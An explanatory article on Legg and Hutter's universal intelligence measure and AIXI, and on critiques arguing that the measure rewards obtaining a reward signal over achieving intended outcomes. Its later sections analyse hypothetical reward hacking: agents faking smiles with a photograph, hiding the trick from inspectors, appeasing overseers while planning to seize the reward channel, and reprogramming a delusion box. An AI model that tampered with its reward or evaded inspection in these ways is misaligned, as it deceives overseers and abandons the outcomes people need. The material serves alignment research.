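# Formal definitions of machine intelligence and whether they measure goal achievement

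## Background: intelligence defined as expected reward across environments

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how capable an agent is. An agent is anything that receives perceptions and chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. An agent's score, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the total reward it can expect to collect across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter sketched the idea in a two-page conference paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), and worked it out at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

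Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to systems whose bodies, senses and surroundings may have nothing in common with ours. IQ scores were unsuitable because they compare a person with other people, and a population of machines has no stable average to compare against. The Turing test was also unsuitable. A machine passes it if judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's, and a common complaint is that this tests for humanness, including typing errors and slow arithmetic.

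Researchers still use the measure as a reference point. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, use it to place human-level AI, superintelligence and a theoretical maximum on one continuum, though they say they do not use the score literally. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also includes it among the candidates for a universal definition.

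### Agents, environments and histories

Legg and Hutter began with what psychologists had written about intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) reports that they surveyed some 70 informal definitions. Most of these treat intelligence as a property of an individual interacting with something outside itself. They also relate intelligence to success, which implies an objective, and assume that the individual cannot fully know its surroundings in advance, since it would then have nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter combine these features in an informal definition: how intelligent an agent is depends on its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately leave out faculties that others list, such as reasoning and planning, because they treat intelligence as the effect of whichever such faculties a system has.

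In the formal version, agent and environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, the agent answers with an action from some finite set (left, right, up, down, say), and the exchange goes on without end. Each perception has two parts: an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is a number between 0 and 1. The record of everything exchanged so far is the history:

$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 a_3 \dots$$

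An agent is a rule π that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history, and an environment is a rule μ that does the same for perceptions. Neither definition restricts how the rule is implemented. The agent may be a learning algorithm, a human pressing buttons or an enormous table of precomputed answers. Legg and Hutter accept even the table, provided it performs well across a huge range of problems.

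"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" illustrates the set-up with a game. The environment tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses the number of heads: 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess gets a reward of 1 and a wrong guess gets nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head turns up half the time and each of the other outcomes a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, the probability of two heads is 0.81 and the probability of one head is 0.18. An agent that keeps count will soon switch to guessing 2, while an agent that always guesses 1 will be wrong most of the time.

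### Why the goal takes the form of a reward

Legg and Hutter require an agent to have a goal, because an agent without one might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence. They considered two ways of supplying the goal. A designer could build it in, but then each agent would have only one, and they wanted agents flexible enough to take on many. Or someone could explain the goal in language, as people do with each other, but even cats and dogs lack the necessary command of language, and the measure has to cover very simple learning programs.

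Reward is a signal that indicates how good the agent's present situation is, and the agent's task is to get as much of it as possible. Every agent therefore has the same built-in goal in a narrow sense, but the framework puts no limit on what causes reward, so an agent may be rewarded for winning a game or solving a puzzle. Similarly, a dog in training always wants the treat, but the trainer decides whether to give it for a jump or a handshake. Because rewards are part of the environment, the mathematics does not specify goals separately, and two different tasks in the same room count as two environments.

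Drawing on the literature on animal testing, Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a low score does not show whether an agent failed at the task or never found out what the task was. Hutter had earlier argued, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), that reward should pass only from environment to agent because humans will eventually be the environment of such agents and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". This argument assumes that the reward the agent receives matches what people dictate.

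### Adding up the reward

"As much reward as possible" is ambiguous about time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 per cycle on average, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles, the first has about 90 and the second 36. Their totals are equal at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later reward counts.

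The standard remedy in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward *i* steps ahead then counts for only γ<sup>*i*</sup> of its face value. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps away as 0.004. An agent planning under such a discount looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) cycles ahead, which here is 20. But for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one, and each choice of γ yields a different measure, where Legg and Hutter wanted a single one. They considered weights of 1/*i*², under which an agent looks ahead in proportion to its age, and in the end settled on something simpler. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then the plain expected total:

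$$V_\mu^\pi := \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

The preference between early and late reward is now built into each environment's reward schedule. The coin game described above does not qualify because its total reward can grow without limit. A version in which the reward for a correct guess halves every round (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) does qualify. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has a value of 0.5 in this version, always guessing 0 has a value of 0.25, and guessing at random has a value of 1/3. Without some condition on the rewards, *V* may not exist. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of an environment whose rewards alternate between +1 and −1 forever, so the running total never settles.

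### Weighting the environments

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as the widest range they think reasonable, the set *E* of all computable environments that respect the bound on reward. An environment is computable if a program could work out its probabilities. It can still involve chance, since a program can give the odds of a coin toss without predicting the toss. Legg and Hutter point out that no known law of physics falls outside this class. Some environments have to count more than others, because equal weight cannot be spread over an infinite set.

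Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They argue that an agent does not know which environment it is in, and that many hypotheses fit its history so far. Occam's razor recommends choosing the simplest. IQ tests already reward this habit. A test-taker asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. If using the razor is part of intelligence, a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents for using it, and giving simple environments more weight achieves this. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

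To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

Here *p* is a program, *l*(*p*) is its length, and 𝒰 is the reference machine, the particular universal Turing machine that runs the programs (a choice that can affect how agents rank). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the record itself will print it. For an environment, *K*(μ) is in effect the length of its shortest description. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment counts for 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>. Universal intelligence is the sum of an agent's values, each multiplied by its weight:

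$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Υ therefore also lies between 0 and 1.

An environment can be complex in this formula's sense without being difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with intricate workings that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal in it, so it adds the same amount to every agent's score. That amount is small because the environment has a long description and therefore a small weight.

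Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows that the formula credits choices that are likely to succeed, even when they turn out badly. A stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on "Yes", but in this game the thirteenth "Yes" gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who happens to say "No" survives. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

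They can be right, depending on the weights. If each note scores 1/20, saying "No" to the thirteenth note loses 0.05 in a plain version of the game with no gun and gains 0.35 in the ambush. Once the ambush adds three bits to the program, its weight falls to an eighth of the plain game's, and "Yes" has the higher weighted total across the two games. Being shot lowers the score only because the player collects no more notes.

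### A small example, and where simple agents rank

Suppose only three environments existed, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the most complex one and poorly in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in the two simpler ones. All the numbers are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
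| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The specialist's score is 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.03125, or about 0.069. The generalist's is 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.00625, or about 0.231, more than three times as much. A perfect value in environment C adds no more to the score than a value of 0.125 in environment A.

Legg and Hutter reason in the same way about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight because the rules of chess take many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can do almost nothing outside chess. They rank it below a very crude learner that keeps a table of observations and actions with the rewards that followed, takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and acts at random the rest of the time. The crude learner also ranks above an agent that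 always acts at random, because it picks up at least some of the regularities in its environment.

A longer memory is one of two improvements that raise the learner's score. In an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, the best policy is to alternate actions, but an agent whose table leaves out its own last action cannot learn this. A table that covers the last two cycles is enough.

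The other improvement is foresight, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a playground slide. In cycle *k*, resting at the bottom gives a reward of 2<sup>−*k*−4</sup>, climbing gives nothing, and sliding down in the cycle after a climb gives 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. An agent that always takes the better immediate reward rests forever and collects 1/16 in total. An agent that adds up the next two rewards before choosing alternates between climbing and sliding, and collects 1/3.

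These comparisons are plausible but not proven. Legg and Hutter argue that the crude learner beats the random agent in "almost all" environments, but Υ gives simple environments more weight, so the result depends mainly on how the two agents compare in those. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this weighting because performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The figure of 100 is best read as an illustration. The weights have a finite sum, so environments above some level of complexity must hardly matter, but the formula does not put that level at exactly 100 bits. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to establish which of two more sophisticated agents scores higher. They do not know how high a human would score, and suspect that people might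 not be far above some learning algorithms because the brain is specialised for human senses.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The top of the scale is easier to describe than the middle. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, note that the weighted sum of values equals the value in one blended environment, ξ, which mixes all the computable environments in proportion to their weights. Whatever agent plans best in that blend has the highest universal intelligence, and Hutter had already defined such an agent. He called it AIXI. In cycle *k* it chooses the action

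$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where *m* is the last cycle it plans for, and the agent moves first in each cycle. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes every program *q* that would produce a given course of events in response to the agent's actions, and gives each one a weight that halves with every bit of its length ℓ(*q*). The bracket holds the reward which that course of events would bring. The alternating maxima and sums reflect the agent's position: it picks its own actions, but it has to average over the perceptions that may come back. Programs that contradict the history so far drop out, and in this way AIXI learns.

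AIXI has the highest expected reward under the prior, as Genewein and colleagues put it, meaning the average across environments using weights assigned before any observation. But Hutter shows that no agent can be the best in every environment. In one of his two example environments, a first action of 1 leads to full reward forever and a first action of 0 leads to none, and in the other the reverse is true. An agent that cannot tell which environment it is in will do perfectly in one and get nothing in the other. AIXI is the best on average only if it and the measure use the same reference machine, a condition that *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes explicit.

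AIXI has the highest Υ by construction. Hutter had earlier ordered agents by their expected reward in the blend ξ, designing the ordering to reflect AIXI's equations, and Legg and Hutter derived Υ from that ordering. Theorems about AIXI's behaviour are therefore better evidence for the definition than its first place. The most important one shows that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so at all, which is a reason to think that an agent with a very high Υ would be very good at obtaining reward.

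No computer can run AIXI, and no procedure can calculate Υ exactly, because *K* is not computable. No program can find the shortest description of every object. Legg and Hutter therefore present Υ as a definition of intelligence and leave practical tests for later. They defend this choice by comparing intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define an infinite random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though no finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could have built a sequence that passed despite having a regular pattern. On this view, it is sensible to define the concept first and then look for better tests of it.

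Whether Legg and Hutter defined the right concept depends on how well their formula matches the informal definition it started from. In the formula, π is the agent, *E* is the wide range of environments, and *V* is the "ability to achieve", but no symbol stands for goals. Legg and Hutter say that the goal is implicit in the environment. They concede that this is a simplification, because reward is strictly an interpretation of the environment's state, and a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that read the state and rewarded the agent accordingly. They thought it enough for their purposes to treat that system as part of the environment.

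Reward can stand in for a goal without harm as long as it arrives when, and only when, the goal has been met. But suppose a cleaning robot receives reward whenever its camera shows a clean floor. A robot that cleans the floor and a robot that tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens can have the same *V*. Such cases motivate the objection, pressed by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Υ measures skill at obtaining a reward signal. They raise the question of whether an agent achieves its goals when it obtains reward, or only when it brings about the outcome that whoever set up the reward intended.

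## Deciding what counts as success: reward received or the outcome intended

A measure like Υ needs a definition of an environment, a way to score an agent in one environment, and a weight for each environment. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) examines these choices in Legg and Hutter's measure and argues that it scores the wrong thing. He also objects that their environments never contain the agent, which leads to what he calls the naturalized interaction problem, but his argument about scoring does not depend on this objection.

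### Soares's argument

Soares begins with a prediction problem that Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964. An agent watches a computable source produce one bit at a time, and before each bit it gives a probability that the bit will be a 1. Its score for each bit is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came, so a correct forecast with 90% confidence scores about −0.11 and an even-odds forecast scores about −0.69. Simpler sources get more weight in the overall score. The score depends only on the agent's inputs and its forecasts of them, which is fine here because the agent's whole task is to predict its inputs.

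Hutter extended the problem to agents that act. He kept the computable environments and the preference for simple ones with small changes, but he needed a new way to score agents and chose total reward. Soares writes the resulting measure as LH, which is Υ for deterministic agents and environments. He calls the problem of finding agents with a high LH score "Hutter's interaction problem." AIXI solves it, apart from minor quibbles such as its arbitrary planning horizon. He writes that if agents faced this problem in the real world, building general intelligence would come down to approximating AIXI. He thinks the real problem is different, because we care about what happens rather than what the agent observes.

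In his main example, Soares grants Legg and Hutter a clean boundary between agent and world. The agent's input is a video stream, and it receives reward only when smiling human faces appear in the video. The designer presumably wanted people to be happy. Soares argues that an agent with a high LH score will very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there.

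Closer supervision does not remove the difficulty. Suppose humans hand out the reward themselves and penalise the agent whenever they notice it trying to take over the reward channel. A capable agent learns that the humans control the reward, so it keeps them content while it looks for a way to take control permanently. If the designers instead build a sensor that is very hard to fool, the agent has reason to build a Potemkin village, a façade just good enough to trigger the reward.

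Soares concludes from these cases that a reward-maximising agent serves the intended goal only if achieving that goal is the easiest way to get the reward. He considers this almost impossible to guarantee, because designers cannot foresee every easy route. In 2002, for example, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran an automated search for a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. It found one that used the tracks on its own board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

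To illustrate this condition, suppose an agent works in a hospital ward for 100 cycles and receives a reward of 0.01 for each cycle in which the camera shows a smile. Cheering up the patients takes 20 cycles, after which the camera shows a smile 80% of the time, for a total reward of 0.64. Fetching a photograph of a smile and putting it in front of the camera takes 5 cycles and yields reward in all the remaining 95, for a total of 0.95. If the designers add an inspector who has a probability *p* of spotting the photograph as soon as it goes up and cutting off all reward, the photograph's expected reward falls to 0.95(1 − *p*), and cheering up the patients yields more once *p* exceeds about 0.33. But an agent that spends 20 cycles fetching the photograph and hiding it where no inspector will find it still collects 0.80. Cheering up the patients yields more than an undetectable deception only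 if the deception takes more than 36 cycles to set up.

"Cheapest" therefore has to mean "highest in expected reward, after counting all losses and risks". A maximiser would not choose a trick that takes no effort but earns little reward. The condition also applies only to agents that can find the trick. An agent that can cheer up patients but is too limited to think of the photograph earns 0.64 and does what the designers hoped. A more capable agent that uses the photograph earns 0.95, but the patients' real smiles disappear. As agents become more capable, reward and goal achievement can rise together for a long time before goal achievement falls and reward keeps rising, so good behaviour in a weak agent is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

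Soares's prediction that high scorers will seize their input channels is less secure than his point that the score counts only reward. If the ward takes 100 bits to describe, its weight in Υ is below 10<sup>−30</sup>, so an agent could miss the photograph completely without noticeably lowering its score. The prediction also assumes that whatever lets an agent do well in a huge range of simple environments would work in the ward. That is plausible for a general learner and more so for AIXI, but a high score alone does not establish it. The point about scoring does not need this assumption, because whatever the agent does in the ward, the formula counts only its reward, not what happens to the patients.

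### When the reward is the goal

The formula is correct on its own terms, because an environment μ is a rule for producing perceptions, and the rewards in it need not stand for anything. In the coin game of the previous section, winning just means getting the reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a larger example, AlphaZero, which learned Go from a signal that is 0 until the last step, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. As long as the signal comes from a correct implementation of the rules, AlphaZero can get the +1 only by winning.

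The same holds for a program μ that simulates a ward, a camera and a photograph of a smile, and gives reward whenever the simulated camera shows a smile. Holding up the photograph to the camera is a good move in μ, and it is cheating only relative to a purpose that is not part of μ.

People who use reward in practice always intend it to bring about some outcome. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook calls the reward signal "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) quotes this line and observes that it introduces a third party besides the agent and the environment. The third party has the goal, and the agent receives a number meant to convey it. Something physical has to produce that number. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that even in a board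 game, some sensor or circuit has to work out the score, and an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it.

No choice of weights would let Υ distinguish between receiving reward and achieving the intended outcome. Suppose a nursing robot gives a patient medicine, and the patient goes home and is never heard of again. In one world the patient recovers, and in another the patient relapses. If the robot's perceptions have the same probabilities in both worlds, Legg and Hutter's definition treats the two as a single environment with a single value. The measure therefore excludes any outcome that doesn't affect the agent's perceptions, however much the person who bought the robot cares about it.

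### Ability and disposition

The informal definition refers to an *ability* to achieve goals, which suggests what an agent could bring about. In the formula, however, *V* is the reward the agent actually collects, so a chess master who loses on purpose scores as a weak player. Legg and Hutter disregard any intelligence that an agent has no desire to use because they think it has no practical consequence.

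Υ therefore measures an agent's tendency to obtain reward, and the reader infers an ability from it. The inference works well in one direction, because an agent that reliably gets reward in an environment must be able to get it. It also covers intended outcomes in more cases than the smiling-faces example suggests. In some computable environments, the program calculates the reward directly from the simulated patients' mood, without a camera, so showing a photograph gains the agent no reward. An agent with high values across many such environments can bring about many outcomes, provided that the reward tracks them exactly.

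Suppose two agents behave identically except in the ward with the camera, where the reward does not track the outcome. The reward seeker does whatever yields the most reward, while the faithful agent has a built-in aim of cheering people up and keeps to it even where a photograph would yield more.

| Agent | Reward when it follows the patients' mood | Reward when it follows the camera | Cycles of real smiles in the ward with the camera |
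|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Faithful agent | 0.64 | 0.64 | 64 |

Both agents are equally able to cheer up patients. Υ ranks the reward seeker higher, whatever positive weights the two environments have, but the hospital would rather employ the faithful agent. Legg and Hutter could answer that the faithful agent is less intelligent in their sense because it passes up available reward. That answer is consistent, but they would have to give up the claim that the formula measures the ability to achieve goals in general, because the faithful agent achieved its own goal perfectly.

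Soares's complaint is about outcomes that anyone can observe, so Legg and Hutter's usual defence, that their approach is "unabashedly functional", does not answer it. By this they mean that what matters is how well something works, and they use it to dismiss worries about an agent's insides, such as John Searle's complaint that a system could handle Chinese symbols correctly without understanding Chinese. But anyone who walked into the ward could see whether it was full of cheerful patients or had a photograph taped to the camera. Someone deciding whether to put an agent in charge of the ward needs to know what it will do when the actions that earn reward differ from those that achieve the goal, and a single total of reward does not show this.

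### A separate goal system

Legg and Hutter come close to this objection when answering critics who called it unrealistic to require that an environment's total reward never exceed 1. They reply that such a rule is natural enough for an artificial game. The universe is a harder case because it has no notion of reward for particular agents, so something has to interpret its state as good or bad. In humans the interpreter is internal, as when touching something hot causes pain, so perhaps reward belongs inside the agent. But if the agent had complete control over its reward, the framework would become meaningless, since the perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which they suggest might be the equivalent of a human taking drugs.

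For this reason, Legg and Hutter describe a separate goal system as more accurate, but they then fold it into the environment. This works for their immediate purpose because it is easy to cap the total reward an environment gives. It does not adequately answer Soares, however, because the environment is the part of the world that the agent acts on. Silver and colleagues define the boundary the same way, counting even an agent's body and sensors as part of its environment. Once the goal system is also part of the environment, some environments will let the agent's actions affect it. The delusion box, a later formal device for studying agents that control their own perceptions, makes this possibility explicit. Legg and Hutter's set contains every computable environment that respects the cap, so it includes environments where the agent can affect the goal system and others where it cannot, and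 their formula counts reward from both in the same way.

Keeping the goal system separate would help, but it would not solve the problem of the photograph. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the implemented reward function as typically a computer program that turns information about the world into a number, and points out that an agent may have an incentive to change the program or its output. Securing the program would prevent that, but the photograph would still give it false information. To rule out both problems, the goal system would also have to read the true state of the world, which is possible in a simulation but generally not for a robot.

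Legg and Hutter also worry only about agents with complete control of their reward. An agent that has to fetch a photograph, hide it and keep it in position has only partial control. Its score is still meaningful, because a clumsier agent would have earned less, but it could be mistaken for a measure of how well the ward is doing.

Hutter has since come closer to Soares on how such an agent would behave. In 2003 he wanted humans to use reward to dictate what is good. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that because AIXI maximises reward, it would arguably seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. They give this as one reason for studying versions of AIXI that maximise other utility functions.

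### The case for reward

The main argument for scoring by reward is that reward can express any goal worth having. Sutton's reward hypothesis is that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward, which the agent receives as a single number at each step.

Sutton and Barto use "goal" both for maximising total reward and for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator, as *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out. If a goal is the maximisation of reward, the reward hypothesis is true by definition. It is also trivially true if a goal is a fixed rule of behaviour that depends only on the current state. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows this by assigning a reward of +1 to every action the rule prescribes and −1 to any other.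 The interesting question is whether reward can express accomplishments, or preferences between one course of events and another.

In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, hypothesise that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, and that almost any reward will do if the world is rich enough. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it may need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. On this view, general intelligence does not require Legg and Hutter's large collection of environments, because one reward in one sufficiently complex environment demands many different skills. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how fast an agent would acquire those skills.

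If Silver and colleagues are right, reward is a good gauge of ability, since an agent could hardly collect pebbles by the million without most of the skills on the list. But the pebbles were an arbitrary choice, and the hypothesis doesn't cover whether the resulting abilities serve the person who chose the reward. Silver and colleagues define a reward as a measurement of progress towards a goal, and that measurement can be wrong. A collector that can persuade people and run a company may also be able to tamper with whatever counts the pebbles. The problem is easier to overlook in another of their examples, a kitchen robot that maximises a signal measuring cleanliness, "as judged by occasional human inspection", according to a footnote. This robot is rewarded for a kitchen that is clean during inspections. They expect it to develop enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less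 mess, and the same skill would help it find out when the next inspection is due.

### What it takes for a reward to represent a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what goals have to be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. Where chance is involved, the preference is between lotteries that yield one history or another. They then prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies five conditions, which they illustrate partly with apples, bananas and chocolate:

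- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the goal favours one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some mixture of chances of the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
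- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same first step *t* to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility function *u* over histories such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. A reward follows at once: pay the agent, at each step, the amount by which that step has changed the utility of its history. The drawback is that the payer may have to remember everything that has happened. The fifth condition removes this burden and allows a reward that depends only on the latest step. With the empty history worth 0, the utility of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* is

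$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

If a cleaning robot's mopping has a reward of 1 and its resting a reward of 0, with γ = 1/2 at every step, the history mop, rest, mop has a utility of 1 + ½(0 + ½ × 1) = 1.25. The history rest, mop, mop has a utility of 0 + ½(1 + ½ × 1) = 0.75. The robot mops twice in both, but the goal includes starting early, and the single rule captures this by giving the first history a higher utility.

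Some ordinary aims violate the conditions. Suppose a taxi must be as fast as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. A slow trip within the budget is better than a fast trip that exceeds it. But if each trip is mixed half and half with one that uses very little energy, both averages may fall within the budget. The mixture containing the fast trip is then better, a reversal that the independence condition forbids.

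Risk aversion causes a different violation. An agent first receives 0 or 1, decided by a fair coin toss, and then chooses whether to take another 0 or 1. If it always takes 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it takes the opposite of what the coin gave it, its total is always 1. Someone who scores each policy by its average minus more than twice its variance prefers the second policy, but no reward that ignores the coin's result can make that policy the best. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth condition and fix it by letting the reward depend on more information.

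*The Reward Hypothesis is False* treats cases like these as refutations. It proves that no scalar reward based only on the latest step can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion, or requirements about what could happen as well as what does. Bowling and colleagues accept that such tasks exist and conclude that each must violate one of their assumptions or conditions. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether an aim that violates a condition still counts as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who writes down a reward function should know what they are giving up, including any goal whose parts cannot readily be compared, such as the standard example of justice and mercy.

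Part of this dispute does not apply to Υ. Legg and Hutter's environments may base rewards on the entire history, so they can reward an agent for doing the opposite of what the coin did. Wyeth and Hutter note that representation theorems for reward typically assume that the latest step is enough, which is not true in Hutter's setting. However, Υ restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, so an environment cannot take back a reward it has already given. If the aim is a floor that is clean on Friday, the environment has to withhold the reward until Friday.

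### From a reward function to a physical signal

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". The theorem does refute one possible objection to Υ, that a single number is too limited to express goals, because for any preference that meets the five conditions, some function ranks histories in the same order.

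Soares's objection still holds, because the theorem guarantees only that the right reward numbers exist, while a robot receives whatever numbers its hardware produces. In the ward, a function that rewards real smiles exists and satisfies all five conditions, but the camera computes a different function, which agrees with the first until somebody puts up a photograph. Unusually, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explicitly lists as an assumption that optimising the reward sequence is enough to align the agent with its designer's intentions. It also remarks that ideally an agent that cheated or broke things on the way would get no reward. Withholding the reward would require whoever assigns it to know about the cheating.

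In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that an agent's preferences are only over its own observations and actions, which Soares disputes. The nursing robot's history is the same whether its former patient recovers or relapses, so a robot with such preferences must be indifferent between the two. One could score the history by how likely recovery is, given what the robot saw and did, but the score would then also depend on someone's model of the patient.

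Bowling and colleagues extend their result to a case that fits the hospital better, in which the preferences belong to a designer who is separate from the agent. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) had described the same arrangement in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, with Alice as the designer and Bob as the learning agent. Alice may see things that Bob does not. She might visit the ward, notice the photograph and give no reward, which makes her reward harder to fake than the camera's. But her preferences still range over histories of what *she* observes, so an agent could manage what she observes, as Potemkin did when he arranged what Catherine II saw.

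## Testing the definition on agents that can alter their own reward

With his example of the camera and the smiling faces, Soares informally predicted what a capable agent would do if it could interfere with the source of its reward. Other researchers have modeled the same situation mathematically and shown more exactly which agents would interfere, what it would take for an agent not to, and how much this depends on the environment.

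### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, take AIXI's set-up and add one device. They split the environment into an inner environment, where everything of interest happens, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's senses. Each action now has two parts. One part goes to the inner environment as usual, and the other is a program *d* that the box runs on whatever the inner environment sends out. If the inner environment sends the observation *o*<sup>e</sup>, the agent perceives

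$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box initially passes observations to the agent unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to produce any observations it chooses.

Ring and Orseau also generalise the agent by giving it a utility function, which assigns each history a value between 0 and 1, and a horizon function, which sets the weight of the utility at each future step. Like AIXI, the agent picks the action with the highest expected total weighted utility. They compare four agents that differ only in these two functions.

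The *reinforcement-learning agent* has the latest reward as its utility. It programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and leaves the rest of its observations alone. It does this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability *P* and expects an average reward of *r̄* per step if it has a box but does not use it. Trying the box is worth at least *P* per step, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without one. Not trying it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

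$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}$$

If honest work earns 0.6 per step, the threshold is about 71%. If it earns 0.9, the threshold rises to about 91%.

The *goal-seeking agent* receives no reward. Its utility is 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to boil a kettle, which takes ten steps, but four consecutive observations are enough to make the kettle appear to be boiling. Using the box to produce those four observations is worth at least *P* × 2<sup>−4</sup>, while actually boiling the kettle is worth at most 2<sup>−10</sup>, so the agent uses the box if *P* exceeds 1/64. Removing the reward signal therefore does not solve the problem if the goal is still defined only by what the agent observes.

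The *prediction-seeking agent* earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. In a complicated world, it makes many errors before it learns the pattern. It needs fewer errors to conclude that a delusion box exists than to work out which of the many possible worlds with a box it is in. Once it thinks a box more likely than not, it programs the box to send something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and stops paying attention to the world.

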